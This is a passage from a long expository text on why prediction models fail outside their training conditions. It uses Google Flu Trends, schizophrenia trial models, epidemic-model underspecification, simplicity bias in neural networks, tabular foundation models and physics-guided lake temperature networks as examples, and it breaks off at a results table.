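Ordinary cross-validation may use data from the winter of 2006 to predict the winter of 2004, which no forecaster can do. Forward-in-time validation trains a model on the data up to a cutoff date, tests it on the following weeks, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. Each round has to select the queries again. It should also use the official figures as they stood on the cutoff date, because the CDC revises them for weeks afterwards as late reports arrive.

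Ginsberg's test on 2007–08 was one round of this kind, and the model passed. Cook and colleagues took the similar correlations in fitted and held-out seasons as a sign that the model did not overfit, but the test covered only one more ordinary winter. More rounds within the early data would have removed more chance matches, but they could not have revealed the 2009 failure because every outbreak from 2003 to 2008 was seasonal.

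The later overestimates were different because each new week of operation provided another forward test. For the week starting 1 January 2012, Google estimated 2.86% and the CDC reported 1.74%. Copeland and colleagues describe this as the largest national error before the 2012–13 season. They express it as 1.13 percentage points, which sounds small, but Google's estimate was almost two-thirds higher than the CDC's figure, a serious warning a year before the model's errors made headlines.

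### Last week's figure as a baseline

A forward test also needs a baseline. *The Parable of Google Flu* used a regression on official figures at least two weeks old, adjusted for the time of year. The regression's mean absolute error was 0.31 percentage points, against 0.49 for Google's estimates. Even three-week-old official figures gave better projections than Google's did.

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested an even simpler rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Predicting the figure from the same week a year earlier gave an error of 0.73, so knowing the season was not enough to match either method.

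These comparisons used the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. Katsikopoulos and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with the figures as first released. The rule's error rose to 0.27 and Google's to 0.42, while a regression on the latest figure had an error of 0.24, slightly lower than the rule's.

*Transparent modelling of influenza incidence* attributes the rule's success partly to its simplicity, since a rule with no coefficients cannot overfit. In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle agrees that complex models should routinely be tested against simple rules, but argues that the paper confuses simplicity with adaptability. The history of Flu Trends supports her, because Google's original equation was also simple, but its two coefficients stayed fixed while the rule used new data every week.

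The rule is a good baseline but a poor warning system, because it repeats a number health officials already have and is always a week late when an outbreak begins. Google's search data only had to add information to that number to be useful.

### Combining searches with official counts

Several forward tests suggest that Google's flu estimates improved on predictions made from past official figures alone. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) compared models with and without Google's estimates, refitting both each week from 2010 to 2013. With a training window of 16 weeks, adding the estimates cut the mean absolute error by 21%. The reduction was 53% with a four-week window, where the model without searches had little data to learn from, and 16% with a 32-week window. The study used revised official figures, so its conditions did not quite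 match those a forecaster would have faced.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, corrected for this with an archive of the figures as first released. They trained a random forest on recent official counts and Google's estimates, adding new data each week. Across four seasons, leaving out 2012–13, the forest's mean squared error was 44% lower than that of Google's estimates alone. It was also lower than the error in the CDC's first figures, although those came out about a week later. In 2012–13 the correction reduced Google's error from 5.75 to 0.62, but the CDC's first figures had a lower error, 0.43.

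Google eventually took the same approach. Medical Economics reported that the company planned to integrate CDC data into the system, and the 2014 revision followed. Kandula and Shaman found that this version did not markedly improve on its predecessors. Their correction reduced its error by a further 22%, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also report that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in the winters of 2017–18 and 2018–19, when flu outbreaks were unusually large and long.

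## Predicting recovery in five antipsychotic trials

Google could compare its flu estimates with new official figures every week, but models that predict how patients will respond to a drug are seldom tested on new data even once, because trials are expensive and researchers often have data from only one or two. Researchers cross-validate within a trial and hope that the model will work for later patients. Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models work beyond the original trial in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, using data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. Their models predicted recovery weakly in cross-validation and hardly at all in trials they had not been trained on.

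### The trials and the model

Chekroud and colleagues picked five very similar trials from a data archive at Yale University. The drug company Janssen had funded all five. Each randomly assigned people with schizophrenia to an antipsychotic or a placebo, and measured symptoms on the same scale at the start and after four weeks. The trials ran at 194 sites on four continents and enrolled 1,962 patients, 1,513 of whom had a score at four weeks.

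The main outcome was remission, which requires the core symptoms to be mild or absent. Its frequency varied between trials, and the share of patients whose symptom score fell by at least a quarter varied much more:

| Trial | Patients | In remission | Symptoms down by 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first episode | 321 | 47% | 82% |
| Adults, chronic illness (1) | 430 | 30% | 48% |
| Adults, chronic illness (2) | 481 | 32% | 55% |
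| Older adults | 99 | 24% | 32% |
| Teenagers | 182 | 32% | 26% |

The researchers had 217 predictors for each patient, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, blood and urine tests, the assigned treatment, and combinations of treatment with the other variables. Two of the trials had fewer patients than predictors. To limit overfitting, the team used elastic net, which chooses the coefficients β that

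minimise prediction loss + λ × [α × sum of |βⱼ| + (1 − α)/2 × sum of βⱼ²]

λ controls the strength of the penalty, and α controls the mix of its two terms. The first term in the brackets pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and the second spreads weight among predictors that carry similar information. For each model, the team tried 400 combinations of λ and α in ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times.

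The researchers registered the outcome and the cross-validation design in August 2016, five months before they got access to the data, so they probably didn't choose the analysis to produce a striking failure.

### Four tests of the same models

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients who trained the model | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
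| Ten-fold cross-validation within a trial | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The last row shows the results of a leave-one-trial-out test. The pattern was the same with three other definitions of improvement and with random forests, although the random forests overfitted the training patients even more.

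According to the paper's abstract, the models had "high accuracy" within their own trial, but only the 0.72 they scored on the patients they were trained on fits that description. Guessing scores 0.50, so the models' apparent skill was 0.22 on the training patients, 0.10 in cross-validation and 0.04 in a new trial. Cross-validation removed more than half of that apparent skill, and most of the modest signal that remained disappeared in other trials.

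Even the 0.60 may be slightly too high, because the team chose the penalties using the same folds that produced the score. In the trial of older adults, which had only 24 remissions, the standard error of a chance-level accuracy is about 6 points, so the test could easily fail to distinguish a real accuracy of 0.60 from chance.

The abstract also describes the models as no better than chance outside their own trial, which is a little too harsh because a few results were above chance. PsychiatryOnline's news report *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024) restated this as a failure "to break 50%", although the average was 54%.

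### Features that never vary within a trial

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. The trials may have enrolled patients who were too different from one another. The data may have included too few patients or lacked the right kinds of information. Outcomes may also depend on the context of a trial, such as how it recruits, excludes and treats patients.

Context is a particular problem because it is the same for everyone in a trial. Suppose x is a feature of the patient, z is a feature of the trial, and

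log-odds of remission = a + bx + cz + dxz

Within one trial, z has a single value z₀, and the equation becomes

log-odds of remission = (a + cz₀) + (b + dz₀)x

The data from that trial can determine only the two sums in brackets. Enrolling more patients would not help to determine how much of either sum is due to z.

If c is not zero, a trial with a different z will have a different remission rate, and the model's predictions will be too high or too low for everyone. The patients' ranking stays the same, but balanced accuracy can fall because many patients may end up on the wrong side of the threshold. If d is not zero, the ranking can change too. Suppose one trial keeps its patients in hospital for all four weeks and another sends them home after one. Living alone might make no difference in hospital but reduce the chance of recovery at home. A model trained on the first trial would correctly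 ignore living alone, and cross-validation would support leaving it out, but the model would miss an important predictor in the second trial.

### Why pooling four trials did not help

Training on four trials at once makes z vary, but four contexts are too few to learn how context matters, even though each pooled training set had between 1,032 and 1,414 patients. A constant and any three non-redundant trial features can match four remission rates exactly, so we cannot tell from the data which features are responsible for the differences.

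Pooling trials can also introduce the kind of shortcut found in the pneumonia study, because remission rates differed between trials and a model could identify the trials of teenagers and older adults from age alone. When a predictor has different effects in different trials, ordinary training fits an average effect that may be wrong for all of them. Chekroud and colleagues suggest studying trial-level features directly, or using training methods that favour relationships that replicate across trials, as invariant risk minimisation also aims to do.

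### Which explanations the evidence can separate

If differences between patients were the main problem, predictions should carry over best between the most similar trials. All three successful pairs came from the three trials of adults with a first episode or chronic illness, which seems to fit. But the successes did not recur consistently under other definitions of improvement. Those three trials were also the largest, so they had the best-trained models and the most sensitive tests.

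Comparing the five trials does not separate the effects of differences between patients from those of differences in context, because each trial had its own patients and protocol. Leaving out whole sites within a trial would help, since the patients and clinicians would change while the protocol stayed the same. If a model predicted accurately at the left-out sites but not in another trial, the protocol would become the more likely cause of the failure.

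Missing information would explain why accuracy was only 0.60 within a trial, where the protocol and the kind of patient stayed the same. It would explain the further drop to 0.54 only if the missing factors also differed between trials.

Small samples may account for more of the failure than the comparison between trials suggests. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) reports an earlier analysis of the same five-trial design, which used 125 predictors and counted a 25% fall in symptoms as success. When Chekroud trained each model on a random half of a trial and tested it on the other half, balanced accuracy ranged from 48% to 60.6%. When he left out a whole trial, the range was almost the same, 48.9% to 58.7%. Half a trial was evidently too little data to learn a reliable rule, even for patients in that trial.

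*Complexity of resting cortical activity predicts neurophysiological responses to theta-burst stimulation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that used recordings made at rest to predict people's brain responses to magnetic stimulation. The researchers mixed two cohorts, used half of the people for development and kept the other half for a final test. The model with the best cross-validated AUC scored 0.75 in development and 0.51 in the final test, although both halves included people from both cohorts. Choosing the best of many models can produce such a drop without any change of context.

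### Outcomes that are easier to predict

Some later predictions have carried over to new samples. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, used two studies of antipsychotic treatment, one of 594 Americans with established schizophrenia and one of 323 Europeans in their first episode. They registered their protocol in advance, used nested cross-validation, and predicted outcomes at three months from 91 variables. Each model then faced the other sample:

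| Outcome (measure) | Trained on established illness: own sample | Same model, first-episode sample | Trained on first episode: own sample | Same model, established sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission (balanced accuracy) | 69.0% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| Symptom score at three months (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Percentage change in symptoms (correlation) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

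Models predicting remission and the final symptom score worked reasonably well in the other sample. Percentage change in symptoms was hard to predict in any sample, and models predicting a 25% fall in symptoms failed in the other sample.

The outcomes that carried over describe how ill a patient is at the end of three months, and patients who start with mild symptoms are more likely to end with them. A model can therefore predict these outcomes fairly well without identifying who responds to treatment. Coutts and colleagues accept that this explains part of their results, but argue that their remission model for established illness must also use other information, because it did best among patients with intermediate initial severity. That argument is weak, because a model that used only initial severity would also do best in this group. It would predict the same outcome for nearly everyone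 at each extreme, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 50% there.

Initial severity may also help explain why predictions of remission generalised here but not in the Janssen trials. Initial symptom scores had a standard deviation of 17.8 and 20.0 points in the two samples, compared with 13.2 across the five trials, so a model had more variation in severity to learn from. The studies also differed in other ways. Coutts's patients had a longer follow-up, took cognitive tests and all received a drug.

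Predicting how ill someone is now is easier still. In *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 366 inpatients with depression in Münster, using five variables, including neuroticism and a rating of overall functioning. Across nine other samples, its predictions of current severity correlated at 0.60 with the actual scores, and the lowest correlation in any sample was 0.48. The study covered 3,021 people in total.

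The researchers also tried to identify patients who would be severely depressed both before and after treatment. Only 91 of the 790 patients with follow-up data met that description. When the team left out one site at a time, balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.50 to 0.86. The model for current severity shows that psychiatric predictions can hold across very different samples, but it does not contradict Chekroud's result about recovery.

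### Adding brain scans and early improvement

Joshua Gordon, then outgoing director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told PsychiatryOnline that clinical data are a foundation but have "missing pieces". He suggested adding inexpensive computer tests of functions such as perception and reward processing. Some researchers favour genetic data and brain scans, though Chekroud doubts these are practical at the scale needed for prediction.

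Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, tested whether brain scans help predict treatment outcome in two trials, one Canadian and one American, with 363 patients in total. A model trained on only the clinical variables from the Canadian trial had a balanced accuracy of 0.61 and 0.60 in two groups of patients who took an antidepressant in the American trial. Adding the connections of one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate, raised these figures to 0.63 and 0.65.

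When the team trained the models on the American patients and tested them on the Canadian patients, adding the scans raised balanced accuracy from 0.59 to 0.64. This result is less trustworthy because the team had used the Canadian data to select the brain variables.

Symptom change in the first two weeks improved predictions more than the scans did. Clinical models that included it scored 0.66 to 0.69 when tested on trials they had not been trained on. They also scored 0.66 for patients on a placebo, so they seem to detect patients who are already getting better, regardless of treatment. That may still be useful to a doctor, but it does not help to choose a drug before treatment starts.

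Larger collections of scans have produced mixed results. *Predicting Antidepressant Treatment Response From Cortical Structure on MRI* (2025) pooled 262 patients from six sites and tried several models and ways of representing the cortex. The review *Multimodal AI-based systems in major depressive disorder* (2026) reports that performance in the whole sample was at chance. *Structural imaging predictors of ketamine response in treatment-resistant depression* (2026) reports a better balanced accuracy, 60.0%, in outside groups of patients treated with ketamine. The same model did no better than chance for patients who received only saline, which suggests that it had learned something about response to the drug.

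### How often predictions carry over

Most models in psychiatry are never tested on outside data. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* cites two earlier reviews in which only 20.0% and 29.9% of the studies included such a test.

When researchers do test models on outside data, the drop in performance varies widely. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* (2025) found four studies with external tests, all of which reported lower accuracy. One model lost only 2.3%, while another fell from a balanced accuracy of 78.9% to 59.3%. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) describes a study whose models averaged a balanced accuracy of 70.1% in internal tests, but the only one tested on outside data scored 61.3%. In another study, performance held steady,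 with an R² of 0.41 to 0.45 on data from independent trials.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest avoiding part of the problem by developing a model within one large health system, testing it on later patients in that system, and using it nowhere else. Chekroud co-founded a company that matches patients with mental health treatments, so he has a commercial interest in such models. The proposal follows Keevers's advice to use a model only where someone has validated it.

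## Epidemic models that fit the same early data and predict different outcomes

Early in an epidemic, case counts determine the difference between two rates but not the rates themselves, just as the data from a single antipsychotic trial could determine certain sums of coefficients but not the separate coefficients. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) uses this epidemic example to explain underspecification. A procedure for training and testing models is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently in other conditions, and their test scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

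### Two epidemics with the same first weeks

The standard epidemic model divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered:

- change in S per day = −βSI/N
- change in I per day = βSI/N − γI
- change in R per day = γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. γ is the rate of recovery, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, S/N is close to 1, and the number of infected people grows as

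I(t) ≈ I₀ × exp((β − γ)t)

This curve depends only on β − γ. A disease with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 and one with β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, so cases double about every three and a half days. What happens later depends on the ratio R₀ = β/γ, the number of people each early case infects. If almost everyone is susceptible at first, the largest share of people infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀. The share z who ever catch the disease satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R₀z). Four pairs with the same early growth give:

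| β | γ | Average length of infection | R₀ | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 day | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 days | 1.7 | 9% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 10 days | 3 | 30% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 20 days | 5 | 48% | 99% |

Holding out some of the early days would not help choose between the models. Suppose ten people in a city of a million are infected. After three weeks, the models in the second and third rows both predict about 665 current infections, differing by fewer than two people. Chance alone would make a count of that size vary by about 26. Even after five weeks, when about 1% of the city is infected, the two predictions differ by only about 4%, which changes in testing could easily hide.

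When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early cases with a numerical search, the predicted peak depended on the search's starting values and varied by orders of magnitude. More case counts from the same weeks would hardly narrow this range, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious would, because it would determine γ and therefore β.

### Sunlight or fertiliser

The fertiliser example in Keevers's report has the same structure. Suppose the shaded plots received up to 4 units of fertiliser and yielded about 2 tonnes per hectare, while the sunny plots received at least 6 units and yielded about 5. One model fits a nearly flat line to each group, with sunlight accounting for the 3-tonne difference. Another leaves out sunlight and fits a single S-shaped curve that rises steeply between 4 and 6 units. Both models give the same predictions for every plot in the experiment,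 including any held out for testing. For a shaded plot with 8 units of fertiliser, the first predicts about 2 tonnes per hectare and the second about 5.

Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Giving some shaded plots plenty of fertiliser would distinguish between the two models. Without that test, either model is safe to use only for plots like those in the original experiment.

In the earlier example with features A and B, by contrast, cross-validation clearly favoured the wrong model. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch between training and use, and treat underspecification as a separate cause of failure. In an underspecified problem, one of the models tied for the best score may also work in the new conditions. The analyst can then add a requirement, such as consistency with a physical law, without losing accuracy in the sampled conditions.

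### Changing only the random seed

A neural network has far more parameters than the epidemic model's two, and its training starts from random values. The random seed determines those values and the order of the training examples. If two seeds produce networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data, the training procedure is underspecified.

Researchers look for such differences with stress tests, which check more than a model's average held-out score. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) lists the three kinds that D'Amour and colleagues describe: scoring subgroups separately, testing on data from a different distribution, and making a specific change to an input to see whether the prediction changes as it should.

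McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. Accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average.

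The stress test contained pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". When subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, where guessing would give 50%. A model that assumes a sentence implies anything made of the same words does well on ordinary examples, so the assumption hardly lowers its score on the standard test. However, the runs gave reasonably consistent results in five of the stress test's six main categories.

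D'Amour and colleagues ran similar experiments on images. They trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and then tested them on corrupted versions of the test images:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The spread was 24 times as large on pixelated images as on the originals, but only three times as large on brightened images, even though accuracy also fell by 15 points there. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself indicate underspecification, because all the copies can get worse together.

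Medical models showed the same pattern. Networks that detect diabetic eye disease scored similarly on the usual test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records also differed under stress tests.

In genomics, the arbitrary choice was which genetic variants to use, rather than which seed. A genetic risk score adds up the effects of many variants. Neighbouring variants are usually inherited together, much as fertiliser and sunlight went together in Keevers's plots, so an analyst can use any one of several neighbours. D'Amour and colleagues found that this choice mattered little in the population used to build the score but more in others, where the same variants may not go together as closely.

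Differences between seeds also make it harder to show that one method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate by Christodoulou and colleagues that 86% of papers on classifying medical images had more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming that one method outperformed another. That estimate left out variation between seeds. In simulations that included it, such a claim needed more evidence.

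### How training chooses between models

When several models fit the data equally well, the training method determines which one is learned. For the epidemic model, the result depended on the starting values. Training a neural network also tends to produce simple rules rather than complicated ones, a more systematic effect called simplicity bias. This is one reason neural networks learn the shortcuts described in the section on chest X-rays.

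Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset to test how strong this preference is. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class always paired a 0 with a car and the other always paired a 1 with a truck, so a network could use either half of the image, or both. All four kinds of network they tried were 100% accurate and used only the digit. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made no difference. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

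In a second, more surprising experiment, Shah and colleagues used artificial data in which a simple feature could predict the right answer in 95% of cases and each of several more complicated features could predict it in every case. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, even after a search over many training settings. A model based on the complicated features would have scored higher on held-out data, but training never produced one. Features in real data rarely separate so neatly, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is equally strong there.

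The amount of data also affects the choice. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length in bits, apart from a part that is the same for every model, is

length of the model's description + N × extra bits per label

where N is the number of training examples, and a less accurate model needs more extra bits. Suppose a simple, spurious rule takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.30 extra bits per label, while a more complicated but reliable rule takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.05. The simple rule gives the shorter total until N reaches 900/0.25 = 3,600. With fewer examples, a learner of this kind prefers the spurious rule even though the reliable one predicts better in the sampled conditions.

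To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. Networks relied on colour when trained on small datasets and on shape when trained on larger ones. Across many versions of this experiment and a second one, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

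In the second experiment, more data did harm. The images carried small watermarks that predicted the answer very well in the training environments, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Networks relied on the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, then switched to the watermarks when they had more. More examples from the same conditions therefore help if the reliable rule is more accurate under those conditions, but can hurt if the spurious rule is. The theory does not yet cover overlapping features, which are common in real data, so an analyst cannot use it to predict how much data would cause the switch in a real dataset.

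Changing the training method can change which feature a network uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights, on digit images with an added pixel that spuriously predicted the label. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, relied on it less than networks trained with Muon, a newer one. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learns several features at once instead of concentrating on the most prominent one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found a way to make networks use the vehicles in Shah's images. The better choice of optimiser depends on which feature is spurious, so neither result identifies one that is safe in general.

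### When models disagree and when they err together

An analyst can train several models and compare their predictions for the new conditions. Fitting the epidemic model from many starting values would produce a wide range of peaks, which would clearly show that the data do not determine the answer. Reporting only the average would hide that range. For example, the average of a 9% peak and a 30% peak is about 20%, which neither model predicts.

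Averaging models can cancel errors that differ between them, but D'Amour and colleagues found that the average of 50 models did not always beat the best single one. Averaging helps much less when the models share a bias. Shah and colleagues found that a combination of independently trained networks still used none of the complicated features. Such networks give the same answers even where they are all wrong, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right. All 100 of McCoy's runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 standard test questions wrong, although some of those questions may have been mislabelled.

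Changing the seed therefore finds only the alternatives that one training method tends to produce. A more demanding check is to search for a model that fits the labelled data but predicts different outcomes for the new cases. In Keevers's example, an analyst who fitted only S-shaped curves would never find the explanation based on sunlight, however many times she refitted them.

### Pretrained models for small tables

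A recent approach to small datasets is to supply the missing information in advance by pretraining a neural network on millions of artificial tables, as TabPFN and TabICL do. A user gives TabPFN the labelled rows together with the new ones, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that the model outperforms all earlier methods by a wide margin on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

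Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, describe what the network approximates:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

D is the labelled data, and each θ is one process that could have produced it. The prediction is an average over all these processes, weighted by how plausible each is given the data and the prior. The prior is the mix of processes from which the developers generated the artificial tables. If two processes explain the labelled rows equally well, their relative weights depend only on the prior. With equal prior weights on the two crop models, an ideal version would predict about 3.5 tonnes for the shaded, fertilised plot, with high uncertainty. If the prior strongly favoured S-shaped curves, it would predict 5 tonnes with little uncertainty.

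Pretraining also gave the real networks little practice with new rows unlike the labelled ones, because the labelled rows and the rows to predict in each artificial table came from the same process. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the networks can fail on such rows without any sign of error. *TabPFN*, however, reports that the model sometimes beats specialised methods when the mix of inputs changes.

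*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pretrained models on up to three datasets. One task was to predict whether Americans would vote, with labelled data from outside the South and test data from the South. The paper reports that every model's AUC fell under the new conditions, by 0.003 to 0.060. These drops are small, and some are hard to distinguish from chance. For example, a dataset on home loans had only 278 test rows from the original conditions, so an AUC near 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03.

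Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real rather than artificial data does not make a model more robust. That comparison is doubtful because they class the TabPFN models as pretrained on real data, while Nguyen and colleagues describe TabPFN's training tables as artificial. Loza and colleagues also put Google's TabFM in the real-data group, although elsewhere in their paper they describe its training data as artificial.

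Nguyen and colleagues use deliberate disagreement to warn of failures. Their method needs some labelled rows that the model has not seen, called anchors, and a batch of new, unlabelled rows:

1. Record the model's predictions for the new batch.
2. Briefly retrain the last part of the network to keep predicting the anchors correctly while contradicting its own recorded predictions for the batch.
3. Measure the loss on the anchors.
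4. Compare it with the losses from the same procedure on K batches known to come from the original conditions, and raise an alarm if it is lower than all but a small share α of them.

If the new rows resemble the anchors, the two aims in step 2 conflict, and the loss on the anchors stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can reverse its predictions for them and still classify the anchors correctly, so the loss is low. A low loss therefore means the labelled rows do little to constrain the predictions for the new rows. If all settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 5% and K = 99.

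On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful changes and raised fewer false alarms when changes were harmless. For the main comparison, the researchers chose one setting using data already known to come from changed conditions, so the limit on false alarms does not apply to those results. The proof that the method detects changes covers only extreme ones, and the proof's main condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The method does not use labels for the new rows, so it cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and label if the inputs look the same as before.

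They also tried a version of TabPFN whose developers had retrained it on artificial data that change over time. This version did not close the performance gap, and it made results measurably worse on three datasets, including the waterbird photographs. A prior that allows for some kinds of change can still be wrong about the change that occurs.

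## Lake temperature models constrained by physics

When several models fit the same measurements, a law of physics may rule some of them out. In *Theory-guided Data Science*, Karpatne and colleagues proposed using such laws to guard against spurious relationships in small scientific datasets. A domain constraint is a rule from existing knowledge that limits what a model can predict.

Lake temperature was one of the first test cases for neural networks constrained by physics. It governs the growth and survival of fish, and warmer water helps invasive species and harmful algae to spread. Scientists understand much of the physics, but most lakes have few measurements or none. In several lake studies, penalizing networks for physically impossible predictions made them more accurate, and training them first on simulated lakes helped considerably more. Physical constraints helped less in studies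 of river flow, where networks that had to conserve water predicted ordinary flows about as well as unconstrained ones and extreme floods less well.

### Fewer candidate models, less variance

If an analyst trained a model on each of many small datasets from the same lake, the models would differ from one another. Statisticians call this spread variance, and they call the gap between the models' average and the true relationship bias. Flexible models trained on little data have low bias but high variance. Karpatne and colleagues argue that discarding candidate models that contradict known science can greatly reduce the variance, probably without affecting the bias.

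A simple example shows when this works. Suppose a lake's surface warms by 0.5 °C for each extra degree of air temperature, and an analyst estimates this number from a small dataset with a standard error of 1. About 31% of the time, the estimate will be negative. She knows that warmer air does not cool a lake, so she replaces every negative estimate with zero. A colleague believes, wrongly, that the number is at least 1, and replaces every lower estimate with 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the mean squared errors are:

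| Constraint | Small dataset | 100 times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| At least 0 (true) | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| At least 1 (false) | 0.66 | 0.25 |

With the small dataset, the true constraint removes 41% of the error. It adds a little bias because it only moves estimates upwards, but the drop in variance outweighs this. With plenty of data it has almost no effect, since the estimate is almost never negative. The false constraint also helps when data are scarce, but with more data it makes the error 25 times as large.

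Variance is part of the estimation gap. A constraint can also narrow the conditions gap, but only if the law still holds in the new conditions and the spurious model would break it there. In the earlier example with features A and B, a model that relies on B breaks no law, so no physical constraint would rule it out.

Researchers have several ways to put scientific knowledge into a model:

- They can choose a model form that makes it impossible to break the rule.
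- They can add a penalty to the loss function that grows as the predictions break the rule.
- They can pretrain the model on the output of a scientific simulation and then train it further on real measurements.
- They can build a hybrid with a process model, which is a simulation based on scientific equations. A network might take the process model's output as an extra input, learn to correct its errors, or estimate its settings.

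### A penalty for dense water above light water

In *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017) combined a hybrid model with a physics-based penalty to predict the temperature of two American lakes, Mille Lacs in Minnesota and Mendota in Wisconsin, at any depth on any day. Their network had only three hidden layers of 12 units each. Its inputs were the depth, the day of the year, nine weather variables and the temperature predicted by the General Lake Model, a widely used process model that simulates how a lake gains, mixes and loses heat.

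The constraint follows from the fact that denser water sinks, so density should never decrease with depth. Density depends on temperature Y, in degrees Celsius, through a known formula:

ρ = 1000 × [1 − (Y + 288.9414)(Y − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (Y + 68.12963))]

Suppose a network predicts 20 °C at a depth of 2 m and 22 °C at 3 m. The formula gives densities of about 998.2 and 997.8 kilograms per cubic metre, so the network has predicted heavier water above lighter water. In winter the order of temperatures reverses, because water is densest at about 4 °C. Water at 1 °C can float on water at 3 °C, and the formula allows for this, but a rule that warmer water is always on top would not.

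To calculate the penalty, the researchers convert every predicted temperature into a density and compare each depth with the next one down:

penalty = average over all days and neighbouring depths of max(0, density above − density below)

The pair in the example adds about 0.43 to the sum, and a pair in the right order adds nothing. The network then learns to minimise

squared error on the measurements + λ × penalty + a term that discourages large weights

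where λ sets the importance of the physics.

The penalty uses only predictions, so it needs no labels. Karpatne and colleagues had 3,000 training measurements for each lake, but they could calculate the penalty for every half metre of depth on nearly every day from 1980 to 2016. This gave 299,796 combinations of day and depth for Mille Lacs and 662,781 for Mendota. On 2 October 2012, Mille Lacs had measurements at three depths. A network without the penalty came reasonably close to all three, but below 6 m its predicted density began to fall with depth, an error that scoring the network on the measurements could not have revealed.

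For testing, the researchers held out the middle of each lake's record and trained on the years before and after it. This avoids a random split's habit of putting neighbouring days on both sides. They trained each network 50 times from different random starting weights. The errors are root-mean-square errors in degrees Celsius:

| Model | Error, Mille Lacs | Days with a density violation, Mille Lacs | Error, Mendota |
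|---|---|---|---|
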